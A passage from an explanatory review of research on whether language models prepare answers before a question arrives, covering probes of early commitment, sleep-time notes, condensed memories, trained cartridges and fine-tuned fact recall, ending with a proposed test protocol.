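| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The answer was easiest to read on tasks that required little reasoning. On logical deduction, the other four models scored only 0.69 to 0.78, which suggests that they did much of the reasoning while writing.

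An early answer can also influence the result. When Cox and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But reasoning could still change an early answer. When they inserted flawed reasoning that pointed to a different answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions.

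Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction as the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and the models sometimes invented facts to support it, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Steering by the same amount in an unrelated direction had less effect. But the steering continued through the final answer, so it may have partly acted directly on the choice of "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the steering changed an early commitment. In the one model they tested that was specially trained in reasoning, the probe had some success but steering had little.

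Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured commitment without a probe. At each point in a written response, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each of two final verdicts. They counted the model as committed once it assigned at least 88% to its eventual answer and did not change its preference afterwards. Qwen3-4B committed on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared.

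The model committed to an answer only about 24 to 34 tokens into its response when asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, but after about five tokens when asked which of two sums was larger. It was right on 84% of these comparisons, and the measure of commitment tracked its eventual answer even when that answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues could shift the model's preference by steering, but this didn't reliably change its final answer. Early commitment is therefore well supported as a predictor of the answer, but less so as its cause.

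### How far ahead the hidden states reach

Counting is a stricter test, because general knowledge can't supply the answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked models whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, and trained probes to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, the probes assigned about 51% probability to the right answer after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, barely better than guessing, and 94% after it had counted the last. A smaller model that the researchers had trained specifically on such tasks behaved the same way.

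On questions of common sense and general knowledge, probes could partly read the answer within the first few words. They were less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a rough impression rather than a finished plan. Still, when they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning wherever the early signal was very confident, it skipped 16.2% of the common-sense questions and 12.4% of the general-knowledge ones, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

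Predictions of upcoming tokens quickly became less accurate with distance. In the specially trained model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy generally fell from there to the eighth. Ma and Rui found the same decline on ordinary text, where their probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than guessing by word frequency.

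These limits also bear on whether a model could predict a question that follows a document. The words that distinguish one question from another, such as "shipments" or "manager", may come several tokens after the document ends, which is about as far as the forecasts reach. On this evidence, a hidden state at the end of the warehouse report is unlikely to hold the exact wording of the next question.

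The couplets show that how well probes can predict a later word depends on more than its distance. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than they predicted a word at the same distance in ordinary text, because the verse form fixes what kind of word must come. A report that is nearly always followed by a question about the change in shipments might have the same effect on a model that has read many such reports.

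## Likely questions and unlikely ones

A hidden state at the end of a document seems to predict the text only a few words ahead, which leaves little room for a guess at the next question. Written notes can hold far more, and an experimenter can read them. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models write notes on a context before seeing the question, then tested whether the notes helped more when the question was easy to predict.

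### Notes written before the question

They made their test by splitting existing mathematics problems into a context and a question that arrives later. In one competition problem, the context describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of *n*. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question asks how many values of *n* up to 2024 let Bob force a win. A model could work out from the context alone that Bob wins whenever *n* leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. It could hardly prepare the answer, 809, because the limit of 2024 appears only in the question.

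During what Lin and colleagues call sleep time, the model rewrites the context up to ten times, adding whatever it can infer. It then answers from the rewritten version, without the original. For the competition problems, they instructed the model to predict how the problem might continue and to compute results that could help. When it answered, they told it to look in its notes for "potential questions and answers and intermediate reasoning traces". These instructions encourage both stored answers and reusable results, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show which of them produced it.

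The tests ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 7,500 school problems, and o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 60 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Stronger models have since replaced all of these. With notes, the models matched their ordinary accuracy using only about a fifth as many tokens after the question, although o1 gained little. More work during sleep time raised accuracy further for a similar number of tokens after the question, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. On the school problems, the extra work produced several independent sets of notes, and five sets usually helped more than ten.

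The advantage disappeared when the model could write at length after the question. At the largest budgets on the school problems, the models without notes did slightly better. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant notes are a distraction. Since the notes replace the context, the rewriting may also have lost or garbled information. The same reversal appeared in 33 programming tasks, which they scored by comparing the files an agent changed with those human programmers had changed. Exploring the code in advance saved up to about a third of the answer-time tokens at small budgets, but the unprepared agent did better at large ones. The prepared agent tended to edit more files.

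Notes also cost something to write. Lin and colleagues counted a token produced after the question as ten times as expensive as one produced before it, because a user is waiting and fast computation costs more:

average cost per question = (preparation tokens ÷ number of questions) + 10 × tokens per answer

The test of sharing used 1,595 contexts from the school problems, and o3-mini wrote about ten further questions for each. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower than in the single-question baseline. Preparation was less cost-effective when a context had only a few questions.

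One of these contexts lists the toys that Sofia gets out for her brother, and the original question asks how many bouncy balls she bought. Solving it produces the intermediate results 38, 76, 117 and 271, and four of the ten extra questions ask for those numbers. A model that prepared for the original question could therefore reuse its results to answer them. But o3-mini was told to write questions that someone could plausibly ask about the context, so the 2.5-fold saving applies to likely questions, and a model might also have guessed these four one by one.

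### Did the model guess the question?

To measure question predictability, Lin and colleagues used Llama2-70B, a 2023 open model that had learned only to continue text. They had it read each context and recorded the probability it gave to the words of the real question:

log P(question | context) = sum over the question's words of log P(word | context and the words before it)

They sorted the school problems into five equal groups by this score and compared accuracy with and without notes at the smallest answer-time budget, where the instructions required a single-sentence reply. The notes helped more when the questions were more predictable, in both the easier and the harder problem sets.

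A separate context-only baseline tested whether the questions were obvious from the context. The model saw the context, guessed the most likely question and answered its own guess. It did much worse than the model with notes on both school and competition problems, so one guess is not enough to explain the results. However, notes have room for many guesses and their answers, which this baseline did not test.

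Stored answers would explain the widening, because *S* in the accuracy formula, the share of questions answered in advance, is higher among predictable questions.

Reusable results could produce the same pattern. In the most predictable question in the harder set, a juggler has 240 balls, a quarter of them tennis balls and the rest golf balls, and the text gives the fractions of each kind that are coloured and marked. The question asks how many marked balls there are in total. A model that merely works through the text gets 4 marked tennis balls and 30 marked golf balls, so it can answer with one addition without having guessed the question. Predictable questions are often about the quantities a story keeps returning to, and any careful set of notes would include those.

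Difficulty is a third explanation, since Lin and colleagues describe the more predictable questions as "far simpler". Simpler questions could gain more from notes even if the model did not guess them in advance. Their answers lie only a step or two from the text, so a model that writes down everything it can infer is more likely to have reached them, and a one-sentence reply leaves no room to finish a longer calculation. But a model without notes already gets many simple questions right, so notes could instead help less on them.

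The examples that Lin and colleagues print only half support their description. In the easier set, the most predictable question (how many grapes can Yusuf harvest in two years?) takes three arithmetic operations, and the least predictable takes five. But in the harder set, the most predictable question, about a juggler, takes seven operations, and the least predictable, about two people who walk home for their wallets and then set out again, takes three. Four examples can't settle the matter for 7,500 problems, but they suggest that the score mixes several things. The least predictable question in the easier set mentions 48 minutes lost to a coffee, which is not in the context, so no notes could have allowed for it. That question also has 28 words, against 9 for the grapes question, and a log-probability summed over words is usually lower for a longer question, whatever it asks.

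The analysis therefore supports the practical rule that notes help most with questions a language model would expect, but it is weak evidence that the model expected them.

### Holding difficulty fixed

A better design would vary how likely a question is without changing the question. In the story about Ann, Ben and Cara, "how many do Ann and Cara have together?" and "how many more does Cara have than Ann?" both require working out that Ben has 8 and Cara has 11, then taking one more step, which gives 15 for the first question and 7 for the second. The model would first read twenty other stories with their questions. In one condition, 18 of the 20 questions would be about a sum, and in the other, 18 would be about a difference. The model would then write notes on the story about Ann, Ben and Cara and get one of the two questions.

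Each question is now likely in one condition and unlikely in the other, so the effects of its length, wording and number of steps cancel out. For each question type, the experimenter takes the model's accuracy when that type was common, minus its accuracy when the type was rare, and averages the two differences. If the notes hold finished answers, this average should be nearly as large as the whole gain from taking notes. If they hold 8 and 11, it should be close to zero, though accuracy in both conditions should still be higher than without notes.

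The twenty stories would also teach the model how to answer the common type of question, which could help it after the question arrives. The experiment needs a second pair of conditions with the same stories and no notes to subtract that effect. It should also run with several limits on how much the model can write after seeing the question, since a capable model may reach the same accuracy either way and differ only in how much it has to write. The experimenter can read the notes to check whether they contain 15, 7, or just the numbers that lead to both.

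Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Wait to Reply*, came close to this. Their system predicts several possible replies while a user is typing and reasons about each one. When the real reply arrives, the system picks the closest prediction and reuses its reasoning up to the first word that the model would not plausibly have written in response to the real reply. The model then continues afresh from that point.

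In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. The experimenters could control whether the predictions were right while keeping the games the same. The figures are for Qwen3.6-27B, with waiting time calculated at 100 tokens per second.

| Preparation | Replies it had predicted | Accuracy | Wait per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 81.1% | 2.15 s |
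| Several predicted replies | 100% | 82.7% | 1.03 s |
| One predicted reply | 61% | 82.2% | 1.29 s |
| A deliberately wrong reply | 0% | 83.0% | 2.56 s |

A correct guess halved the wait, and a wrong one made it longer than it would have been with no preparation. Accuracy hardly changed, because the check discards reasoning that doesn't fit. This is clear evidence about one kind of preparation, in which the system prepares complete responses to particular replies and discards everything after the first mismatch, including later parts that might have suited a different reply. It doesn't show how well preparing reusable results would have worked.

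The saving was also smaller on tasks with less predictable users, falling from 52% in 20 Questions to 44% when a simulated patient described symptoms and 24% when a simulated user explained an open-ended request. These tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison has the same weakness as Lin and colleagues' five groups.

### Memory written before the request

Assistants that run for weeks face the problem on a larger scale. They can't keep every conversation in context, so many condense the past into summaries or lists of facts before anyone has asked about it. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 such systems with plain retrieval, which keeps the original history and searches it for passages that resemble the question. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, all 11 scored 1.2 to 40.4 points below plain retrieval with two rounds of searching,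 across three underlying models. On two tests with more complex questions, a few systems scored higher, by at most 3.9 points.

The condensed memories answered some questions that retrieval missed, but failed on more questions that retrieval got right. Condensing had deleted the relevant detail, split it up or reworded it so that the search no longer found it.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, traced these losses to individual sentences. They cut paragraphs to about a quarter of their length with one question in mind, then asked the other questions about the same paragraphs. In one example, a model kept the two sentences showing that Pushkin was a published and recognised author. The next question asked what was happening to him in 1820, and the model's probability for the right answer fell from 0.99 with the full text to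 0.00.

Across 300 paragraphs, choosing sentences for the first question raised accuracy on it by 11.4 points, compared with deleting sentences at random. The gains on the later questions, against the same baseline, were these:

| What remained of the paragraph | Gain on later questions (points) |
|---|---|
| Sentences chosen for the first question | −0.4 |
| Sentences the model expected questions about | −0.8 |
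| Summaries written for the first question (two models) | −2.9 and +0.9 |
| Summaries written for unknown later questions (same two models) | +7.6 and +10.9 |
| Words that a program rated important, without any question | +12.5 |

The second row is the most direct test of guessing. The model judged whether a reader was likely to ask about each sentence, and the sentences it picked were no more useful for answering later questions than a random quarter of the sentences. With about eleven questions per paragraph, the questions probably ranged over most of the text, so no quarter of the sentences could have answered them all. The word-deleting program did better by keeping words from across the text. It dropped words like "the" and "of" and kept 48% of the meaningful words in the sentences that later answers needed, compared with 26% for random deletion.

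The near-zero average in the first row combines two opposite effects. Later questions that depended on some of the same sentences as the first gained 4.3 points, and those that depended on other sentences lost 2.9. Preparing for one question helped with another to the extent that they shared evidence, much as Ben's 8 helps with every question that involves Ben.

The ranking changed when Yao and colleagues used records of a customer-service agent, whose later steps needed exact order and product numbers. Selecting for the present step gained 22.3 points on later steps, while deleting words showed no clear gain. The number that a later step needed was kept in 66% of cases after selection and in 52% after deleting words. A method designed to anticipate later steps gained another 12.8 points on later steps but lost 10.6 on the present one. About half of the 12.8-point gain came from fewer refusals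 to answer.

Anticipation can also work without storing any answers. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions that a colleague has a serious seafood allergy and a month later asks where to take the team for dinner. The two messages are so different that a search by similarity misses the connection. When T-Mem stores a conversation, a model also writes down situations in which the conversation might matter, and a later search can match the request against those.

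T-Mem scored 80.26% on ordinary questions about past conversations and 74.81% on questions with only an indirect link to the information they needed. The other systems scored 28 to 50 points lower on the indirect questions than on the ordinary ones. Removing the predicted situations lowered T-Mem's score by 0.08 points on the ordinary questions and 12.47 on the indirect ones. Also removing the plain descriptions of each conversation increased these losses to 0.40 and 22.19 points. A benchmark of ordinary questions would therefore have shown almost no benefit from this preparation, which used part of the 15.6 million tokens T-Mem needed to store ten conversations. Guo and colleagues predict kinds of situations, and the stored evidence stays the same whichever one arises. This makes T-Mem a fairly good example of task-relevant anticipation, though the prediction improves the search more than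 the reasoning.

### Waiting for the request

*General Agentic Memory Via Deep Research* (2025) argued that any memory written in advance must lose information, so a system should keep the full history and do most of the processing once it has the request. It called the two approaches "ahead of time" and "just in time", after the two ways of compiling a program.

*Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, in which a model repeatedly searches and reads the stored history until it has enough to answer. On questions about long conversations, it scored 52.09 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. Four ahead-of-time systems with the same underlying model scored between 31.67 and 41.17. Training accounts for some of that lead, but the untrained version still scored 48.59. Plain retrieval also beat all four, with 43.37.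 Doing the work after the question arrived took 13.81 seconds per question.

Agents that learn from earlier tasks show a similar difference. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, kept complete records of past tasks and had a model write advice from them only once it could see the new task. On a simulated shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Pro with no special training had a success rate of 61.0% using this method, compared with 41.0% using a system that wrote down general skills after each task. Zhou and colleagues found that keeping complete records also helps separately, so the 20-point difference is not due to timing alone.

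Looking ahead can still help after the request arrives. In *Thinking Ahead* (2026), by Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, a model that learns of a user's plan to join a sports league first imagines the next steps, such as checking the schedule or physical fitness, and searches the user's history for each. This finds an old knee injury that a search based on the original request would have missed. On 535 requests chosen because they barely resembled the facts they needed, the method found nearly three times as many of those facts as the strongest alternative. It imagines situations much as T-Mem does, but it starts from a real request, so it has far fewer to cover.

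A system can also wait for the question before compressing a document. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compressing Everything*, trained a model to compress a document and a question together into a memory, a short set of vectors a quarter as long as the text. On four sets of reading questions, a second model judged its answers correct 2.5 to 9 points more often than those of PISCO, the best method in the comparison that compresses without seeing the question. At a thirty-second of the length, it was ahead on three of the sets and behind on the fourth. These gains are modest, given that the system can't prepare in advance and has to process the whole document again for every new question. If it instead reuses a memory compressed for one question, that memory may work badly for the next, as *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) points out for key-value caches.

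Some of the work can safely be done in advance. Yan and colleagues' system writes short summaries ahead of time, only to help it find things in the full history. Without them, its score fell from 52.09 to 49.06 and each answer took about three seconds longer. According to *MemForest* (2026), summaries written in advance help with requests for an overview but add little when someone asks for a single fact. One such summary starts to save tokens after about 12 requests that each cover eight conversations. In tests by He and colleagues, searching the original history alongside a condensed memory raised one system's accuracy on LongMemEval from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the 81.4% for plain retrieval.

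## Questions used in training and questions never seen

A system can also prepare by training on a document with generated practice questions, which an experimenter can later compare with the test questions.

Practice questions address a problem that Allen-Zhu and Li described in 2023, in an earlier paper of the series that includes Ye and colleagues' study. They trained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. Models that had seen each biography in only one wording could reproduce the text but failed nearly all the test questions, while models that had seen several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, could answer most of them. Probes suggested a reason for the difference. After varied training, the probes could read a person's details from the hidden state at the person's name,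 but after training on a single wording, they could do so only once the model had also processed the words that came before those details in the biography.

### Training a small cache

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *Cartridges* when they tried to replace a document's key-value cache with a much smaller one. The full cache grows with the text, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 GB of memory to answer a single question about 128,000 tokens. A cartridge is a short cache that they train once for a document and then load for every question about it.

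The researchers first trained the cartridge to predict the next word of the chipmaker AMD's annual report. The model could then recite the report almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it did badly on most other requests. The test set had eight types of question, including single facts, facts from two distant sections, counting, calculation, summaries and unusual requests such as writing a poem about the report.

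Their solution, which they call Self-Study, has four steps:

1. Start the cartridge from the keys and values that the model computes for the document's first *p* tokens. Freeze the model's weights, so that training can change only the cartridge.
2. Pick a random chunk of the document, usually 512 to 4,096 tokens long. Give it to the model with a general instruction, such as to ask a question about the chunk, to request a summary, or to think of a task that someone could do with the information.
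3. Give the same model the chunk and the new question, without the instruction, and record its answer.
4. Run this exchange through the model with the chunk in context, and again with only the cartridge. Adjust the cartridge to bring the second set of predictions closer to the first.

Steps 2 to 4 then run on tens of thousands of exchanges. The loss adds up the mismatch at each position *i*:

loss = Σᵢ KL( P(next token | chunk, exchange up to *i*) ‖ P(next token | cartridge, exchange up to *i*) )

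Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Training a good cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, so the method is worthwhile only when people ask many questions about the same text.

### What the training adds to the answers

Training the cartridge to match the model's probabilities gives it more information than training it on the written answers alone. Suppose a practice answer about the warehouse report reads "Shipments rose by 70 crates". Training on the text alone rewards the cartridge only for predicting "70" after "by". The model with the report in context might put 80% of its probability on "70" and divide the rest among "about", "seventy" and "21%". The cartridge is trained to match all of these probabilities, including the one for "21%", the percentage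 increase, which answers a slightly different question.

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared two training methods on the same generated exchanges. Training to match probabilities scored about 8 points higher than training on the written answers in a translation test, and 3.7 points higher on questions about patient records. Scores were still rising with more training, so the simpler method of training on written answers might catch up if trained for long enough.

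Using five kinds of instruction for the practice questions instead of one also raised the translation score from 24.1 to 32.0 and accuracy on patient records by about 5 points. It made no difference on a set of research papers, where most questions ask for a single fact. This pattern fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied descriptions of facts help a model use them to answer questions. The number of questions probably matters too. An earlier method, Long Input Fine-tuning, gained little from generated questions, and Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that this was because it used only ten.

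None of this settles whether a cartridge holds answers or something more reusable. A cartridge trained on tens of thousands of exchanges may store a very large number of answers, and the probabilities could simply add more. Settling the question requires test questions that differ from the practice questions.

### How far the test questions were from the practice questions

The patient records cover ten fictional patients in about 100,000 tokens. The test questions are multiple choice, with five options. Some are about which examination a patient never had, and others are about the order of a patient's scans. The instructions that produced the practice questions mention neither medicine nor multiple choice, so on the scale of novelty set out earlier, the test questions have at least new wordings and new targets. The questions about order are more novel, because a single patient's record is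 around 10,000 tokens long, more than any chunk, so one practice answer could not always have covered the whole sequence.

Cartridges worked as well as the full text on these questions with up to 10 times less memory, and on questions about 16 research papers with up to 100 times less. But the model was small. In one comparison of designs, the best cartridge scored 55.6% on the patient records, where guessing gives 20%. This is an overall score, so it doesn't show how many of the questions about order the model got right.

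The closest thing to a new task was translating Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, into English with the help of a grammar book and a few accompanying resources. The translations were scored with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters they share with a reference translation. The full book has 484,000 tokens, almost four times as many as Llama-8B can take in at once, but a cartridge can cover all of it because it is trained on chunks. With this cartridge, the model scored 11 points higher than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context, and matched its score with a 60,000-token selection that people had made for the task.

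Learning to translate from exchanges about grammar would be strong evidence of reusable preparation, but the practice questions may well have included translations. One of the general instructions asks for "practical, real-world tasks" that someone could carry out with the text, and translating a sentence is an obvious one for a grammar book. If they did include translations, this was a test of new sentences more than of a new task. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used translation prompts to train cartridges on the same book, so its results can't settle the point.

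In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a separate Qwen3-8B cartridge for each document in several larger collections. The table gives the model's scores with the right cartridge loaded. Scores for the research papers measure word overlap between the answer and a reference, and the other columns show the percentage correct.

| What the model has | Patient records | Stories and articles | Research papers | Calculations from company reports |
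|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 |
| Cartridge, 2 times shorter | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Cartridge, 20 times shorter | 78.9 | 77.6 | 53.9 | 45.0 |
| Cartridge, 100 times shorter | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.1 | 23.0 |
| Neither | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 |

In the first three columns, shrinking the cartridge fifty-fold lowers the score by less than 4 points. In the last, it lowers the score by almost 40. The questions in that column require calculations such as the percentage change between two figures in a table. A report with a few dozen figures allows hundreds of such comparisons, so practice answers can cover only a small share of them, and the model needs the exact figures to work out the rest. A table of figures also has very little of the gist that helps answer many questions about a story.

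The practice questions caused part of the problem. Hardalov and colleagues found that the model writing them had concentrated on the reports' prose commentary and neglected the figures in tables. They switched to a larger model that writes 20 questions at a time, with instructions to cover different facts, and they took more questions from longer documents. The cartridges in the table already reflect these changes, so the remaining drop probably comes mainly from their lack of room.

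The two teams also seem to disagree about combining cartridges. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained cartridges separately on different companies' annual reports, then joined them in pairs. On questions that needed both reports, the model did better with the pair than with only one of the two. Hardalov and colleagues loaded the cartridges of 20 patients together, and accuracy fell to 26.0%, from 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge. When they trained the cartridges in one another's presence, accuracy with all 20 loaded was 77.8%. Eyuboglu and colleagues combined only two documents and measured the probability of a reference answer, which can improve even when the model would still give a wrong answer. Hardalov and colleagues' test is harder, and it suggests that information from separate training runs doesn't combine reliably unless the training prepares for it.

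### Questions about something else

Every practice question for a cartridge concerns the document, so the training never rewards the model for ignoring the document when a question is about something else. An ordinary cache needs this kind of training less, because the model already has a lot of practice at giving little attention to irrelevant text. Laguna and colleagues tested how a model with a cartridge loaded handles unrelated questions. They required it to behave like the model with the full text on questions about the document, and like the model with no text on all other questions.

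Their unrelated questions were 1,500 general-knowledge items and 541 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. Cartridges lowered accuracy on both sets more than loading the full irrelevant document did. Methods that shrink a cache by discarding part of it lowered accuracy less, but they also preserved less of the document. Eyuboglu and colleagues had checked general knowledge only in passing, to compare cartridges with another kind of trained add-on. In their results, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.3% with a large cartridge.

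With a cartridge of patient records loaded, the model put the Dalai Lama's birth in 1955, twenty years too late, and cited a sentence that isn't in the records. When asked for a short biography of "John Doe" without commas, it described a man with pancreatic cancer. That response passed because the test checked only the commas, the formatting and the name. The model also supported some correct answers with invented quotations, so accuracy alone understates the problem.

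The clearest numbers come from questions whose answers were not in the loaded document. Laguna and colleagues paired each of two cartridges with 50 questions about other documents from the same field, and counted how often the model replied that the information was missing. With cartridges, it did so on at most 10% of the questions, compared with 36 to 98% with the full text, no text, or two methods that discard part of the cache. With cartridges, it usually answered as though the document contained the evidence. This may be because a model wrote the practice questions from the relevant chunk of text, so the chunk nearly always contained an answer. If so, the cartridge encodes an assumption about what people will ask as well as information from the text.

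Longer training did not remove the damage, and telling the model to use the document only when relevant did not reliably help. Two repairs worked better. The first mixes ordinary requests into the training and teaches the model with the cartridge to respond to them as the model does without any document. A 1% share of ordinary requests helped substantially, and a 5% share caused little or no loss of accuracy on questions about the document, though much larger shares did reduce it.

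The second repair leaves the cartridge unchanged and decides for each question whether to load it. The system compares the new question with a stored set of practice questions and loads the cartridge if the average similarity to the ten nearest is high enough. In tests with three long documents, it accepted over 90% of the questions about the document and rejected over 90% of the others. Because the system relies on similarity to the practice questions, the relevant questions it is most likely to reject are unusual ones, which the model would then answer without any of the information it had prepared.

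### An answer tied to its wording

*Delta N-gram* (Hao Wu, 2026; not the Wu of the pre-caching experiments) shows an extreme form of dependence on practice questions. Some recent models use the last two or three tokens of the text to look up rows in a large table, where each such run of tokens, or n-gram, has its own rows. Wu trained a small network to write new facts into such a table as the model reads. The prototype had 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 2,000 short episodes with facts about named entities, followed by questions from a fixed template.

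With an empty table, the model answered 2 of 16 test questions correctly. After one write it answered all 16, and it still did after a second write added a new fact. When Wu reworded the question but kept the entity's name, the score fell back to 2 of 16.

With only 16 cases, the success rates are uncertain. By an exact binomial calculation, a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate of about 79% or more, and a score of 2 with a rate of about 2% to 38%. The difference between the two wordings is too large to be chance, but the study could have missed a modest benefit after rewording. It also used only one training seed.

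The cause is fairly clear. The table finds its rows by exact tokens, and at only about 6% of its positions did the reworded question read rows that the writing had changed. Wu also tested the model at an earlier stage of training, when the second write still destroyed two of the first answers. Restoring ten rows for words in the question template to their earlier values brought back both lost answers, but reduced the number of correct new answers from 12 to 2. The model had evidently stored much of the answer under the wording of the question.

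This is a property of the lookup, so it is weak evidence about trained memories in general. The model reads a cartridge through attention, which can match a question by meaning, and cartridges do well on questions that people wrote independently. For a much larger model, Wu also trained a writer on ordinary text, without practice questions. The system wrote ten long dialogues into the table, and the model then gave the same refusal to all 1,540 questions about them. It scored 0.44 out of 100 for word overlap, the same as with an empty table, compared with 56.79 when the dialogue was in context. The dialogues had left nothing in the rows that the model reads at the start of an answer.

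### Facts a model can recall but not combine

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so in principle the model should be able to use a new fact in everything else it can do. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested this with facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before training, six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters could answer only 4 to 6% of the questions about single facts.

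For example, the training included "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?", with the answer IGFBP3, and "Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3?", with the answer Mecasermin. The test question combined the two: which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryo? The models answered 97 to 100% of the training questions correctly but only 5 to 18% of the combined ones.

In a second test, the models had to name something that two trained facts share, such as the protein that carries two particular drugs. They got 77 to 98% of these questions right. A model could pass by recalling the answer for either drug, because both training questions had that same answer. Both tests use new types of question, but only the first requires the model to use one fact to reach another.

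To see why models failed on the combined questions, Dai and colleagues copied the hidden state at the name in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer into another layer of the same model. This adds no information from outside the model. With the most effective pair of layers, accuracy on combined questions rose to between 18 and 54%, depending on the model and the database. Copying worked best from early or late layers into middle layers.

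They conclude that fine-tuning stores a fact wherever that is enough to produce the trained answer, but the model's existing machinery for combining facts can use it only in the middle layers. Once the model gets the training question right, the loss is close to zero, so there is almost no pressure to move the fact. In the cases they followed over time, the range of layers from which the copied state worked grew during training. In one case it reached the layers where the model could use the fact without help, and in another it stopped before reaching them.

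The copied states do seem to carry the right facts. In three Qwen models, copying the correct state gave 44 to 54% accuracy on combined questions, against 15 to 19% when the state came from an unrelated fact. The higher figures are an upper limit, because the experimenters picked the layers that worked best. When the same models wrote out their reasoning, they still got most combined questions wrong, scoring 13 to 39%, with the largest model gaining most. Writing down "IGFBP3" turns the combined question into two that the model was trained on, so some of the failure comes from having to do both steps at once.

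To fix this, Dai and colleagues then added a penalty during training that pulls the hidden state at the name, halfway up the model, towards the state three quarters of the way up. Accuracy on combined questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% of its previous value in two Llama models, with no loss on the training questions. These gains support the proposed mechanism, because the penalty uses only the trained facts and no combined questions. But accuracy was low to begin with. If the Qwen models started near the 8 to 11% they reached in the earlier test, they would still fail about four in five combined questions.

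Another way to deal with the gap is to generate the missing questions. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a separate memory model on generated questions and answers, and a second model consults it. Some questions combine several facts or draw on several documents. Others describe a person or thing and ask for its name, to counter the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't get from B to A. This is a sensible way to build a memory, but once the training contains the reversed question, a correct answer to it no longer shows that the model learned the relation in a form usable in both directions.

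### A test protocol

Benchmark questions can be familiar to a model even if nobody copied them into its training data. Laguna and colleagues generated 32,000 question-and-answer pairs for each article of roughly 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, which is at least four pairs per token. The answer to almost any simple question about the article therefore probably appeared somewhere in those pairs. Researchers who report a score on new questions should explain what was new about them.

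The first step is to hold out whole types of question. An experimenter could leave out all calculations, train on the rest, and test on calculations, then repeat this for each type with the same number of practice questions. The experimenter should compare accuracy on the same calculations when training included that type and when it didn't, so that the difficulty of the questions doesn't affect the comparison. A general instruction can produce many types of question, as the grammar book shows, so the experimenter has to sort the generated questions themselves by type.

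Within each type, the same fact should then appear in several forms. Using the facts from the biomedical experiment:

| Test question | Relation to training | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which drug targets the gene IGFBP3? | Same question | Recall of the trained answer |
| What medicine acts on IGFBP3? | Reworded | Access to the fact through different words |
| Which gene does Mecasermin target? | Reversed | The relation in the other direction |
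| Which drug targets the genes expressed in embryo? | Combined | One fact as a step towards another |

The reversed and combined questions must not appear among the practice questions for these facts, though they may appear for other facts. If they don't, a failure might mean only that the model had never seen a question of that form. The set should also include unrelated questions and questions that the document can't answer, given the results with cartridges.

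The experimenter then checks for overlap by searching the generated pairs for the closest matches to each test question and recording whether any of their answers contains the one needed. A search by similarity of meaning would catch rewordings that a search for shared words misses. The earlier accuracy formula assumed a value for *S*, the share of questions with a stored answer, but here the experimenter can count it. If the practice answers cover 60% of the test questions and the model gets all of those right, an overall score of 84% means it also gets 60% of the uncovered ones right. Reporting the two groups separately is better still, since the model may fail on some of the covered questions.

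Finally, the same model should answer every question with the full text in context, which for the combined question means putting both facts in the prompt. This gives a target score for preparation, and it separates poor memory from questions the model can't answer even with the text. If Wu's model hadn't scored 56.79 with the dialogues in context, its score of 0.44 might have meant only that the questions were too hard.

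## Whether a gain comes from the document at all

The target for a memory is the score the model gets with the full text in context. To interpret the memory's score, an experimenter also needs a lower baseline, which is the score with a memory that holds no facts from the document. This baseline can be well above the score with no memory at all, because training a memory also teaches the model how long answers should be, what form they take and which answers are common.

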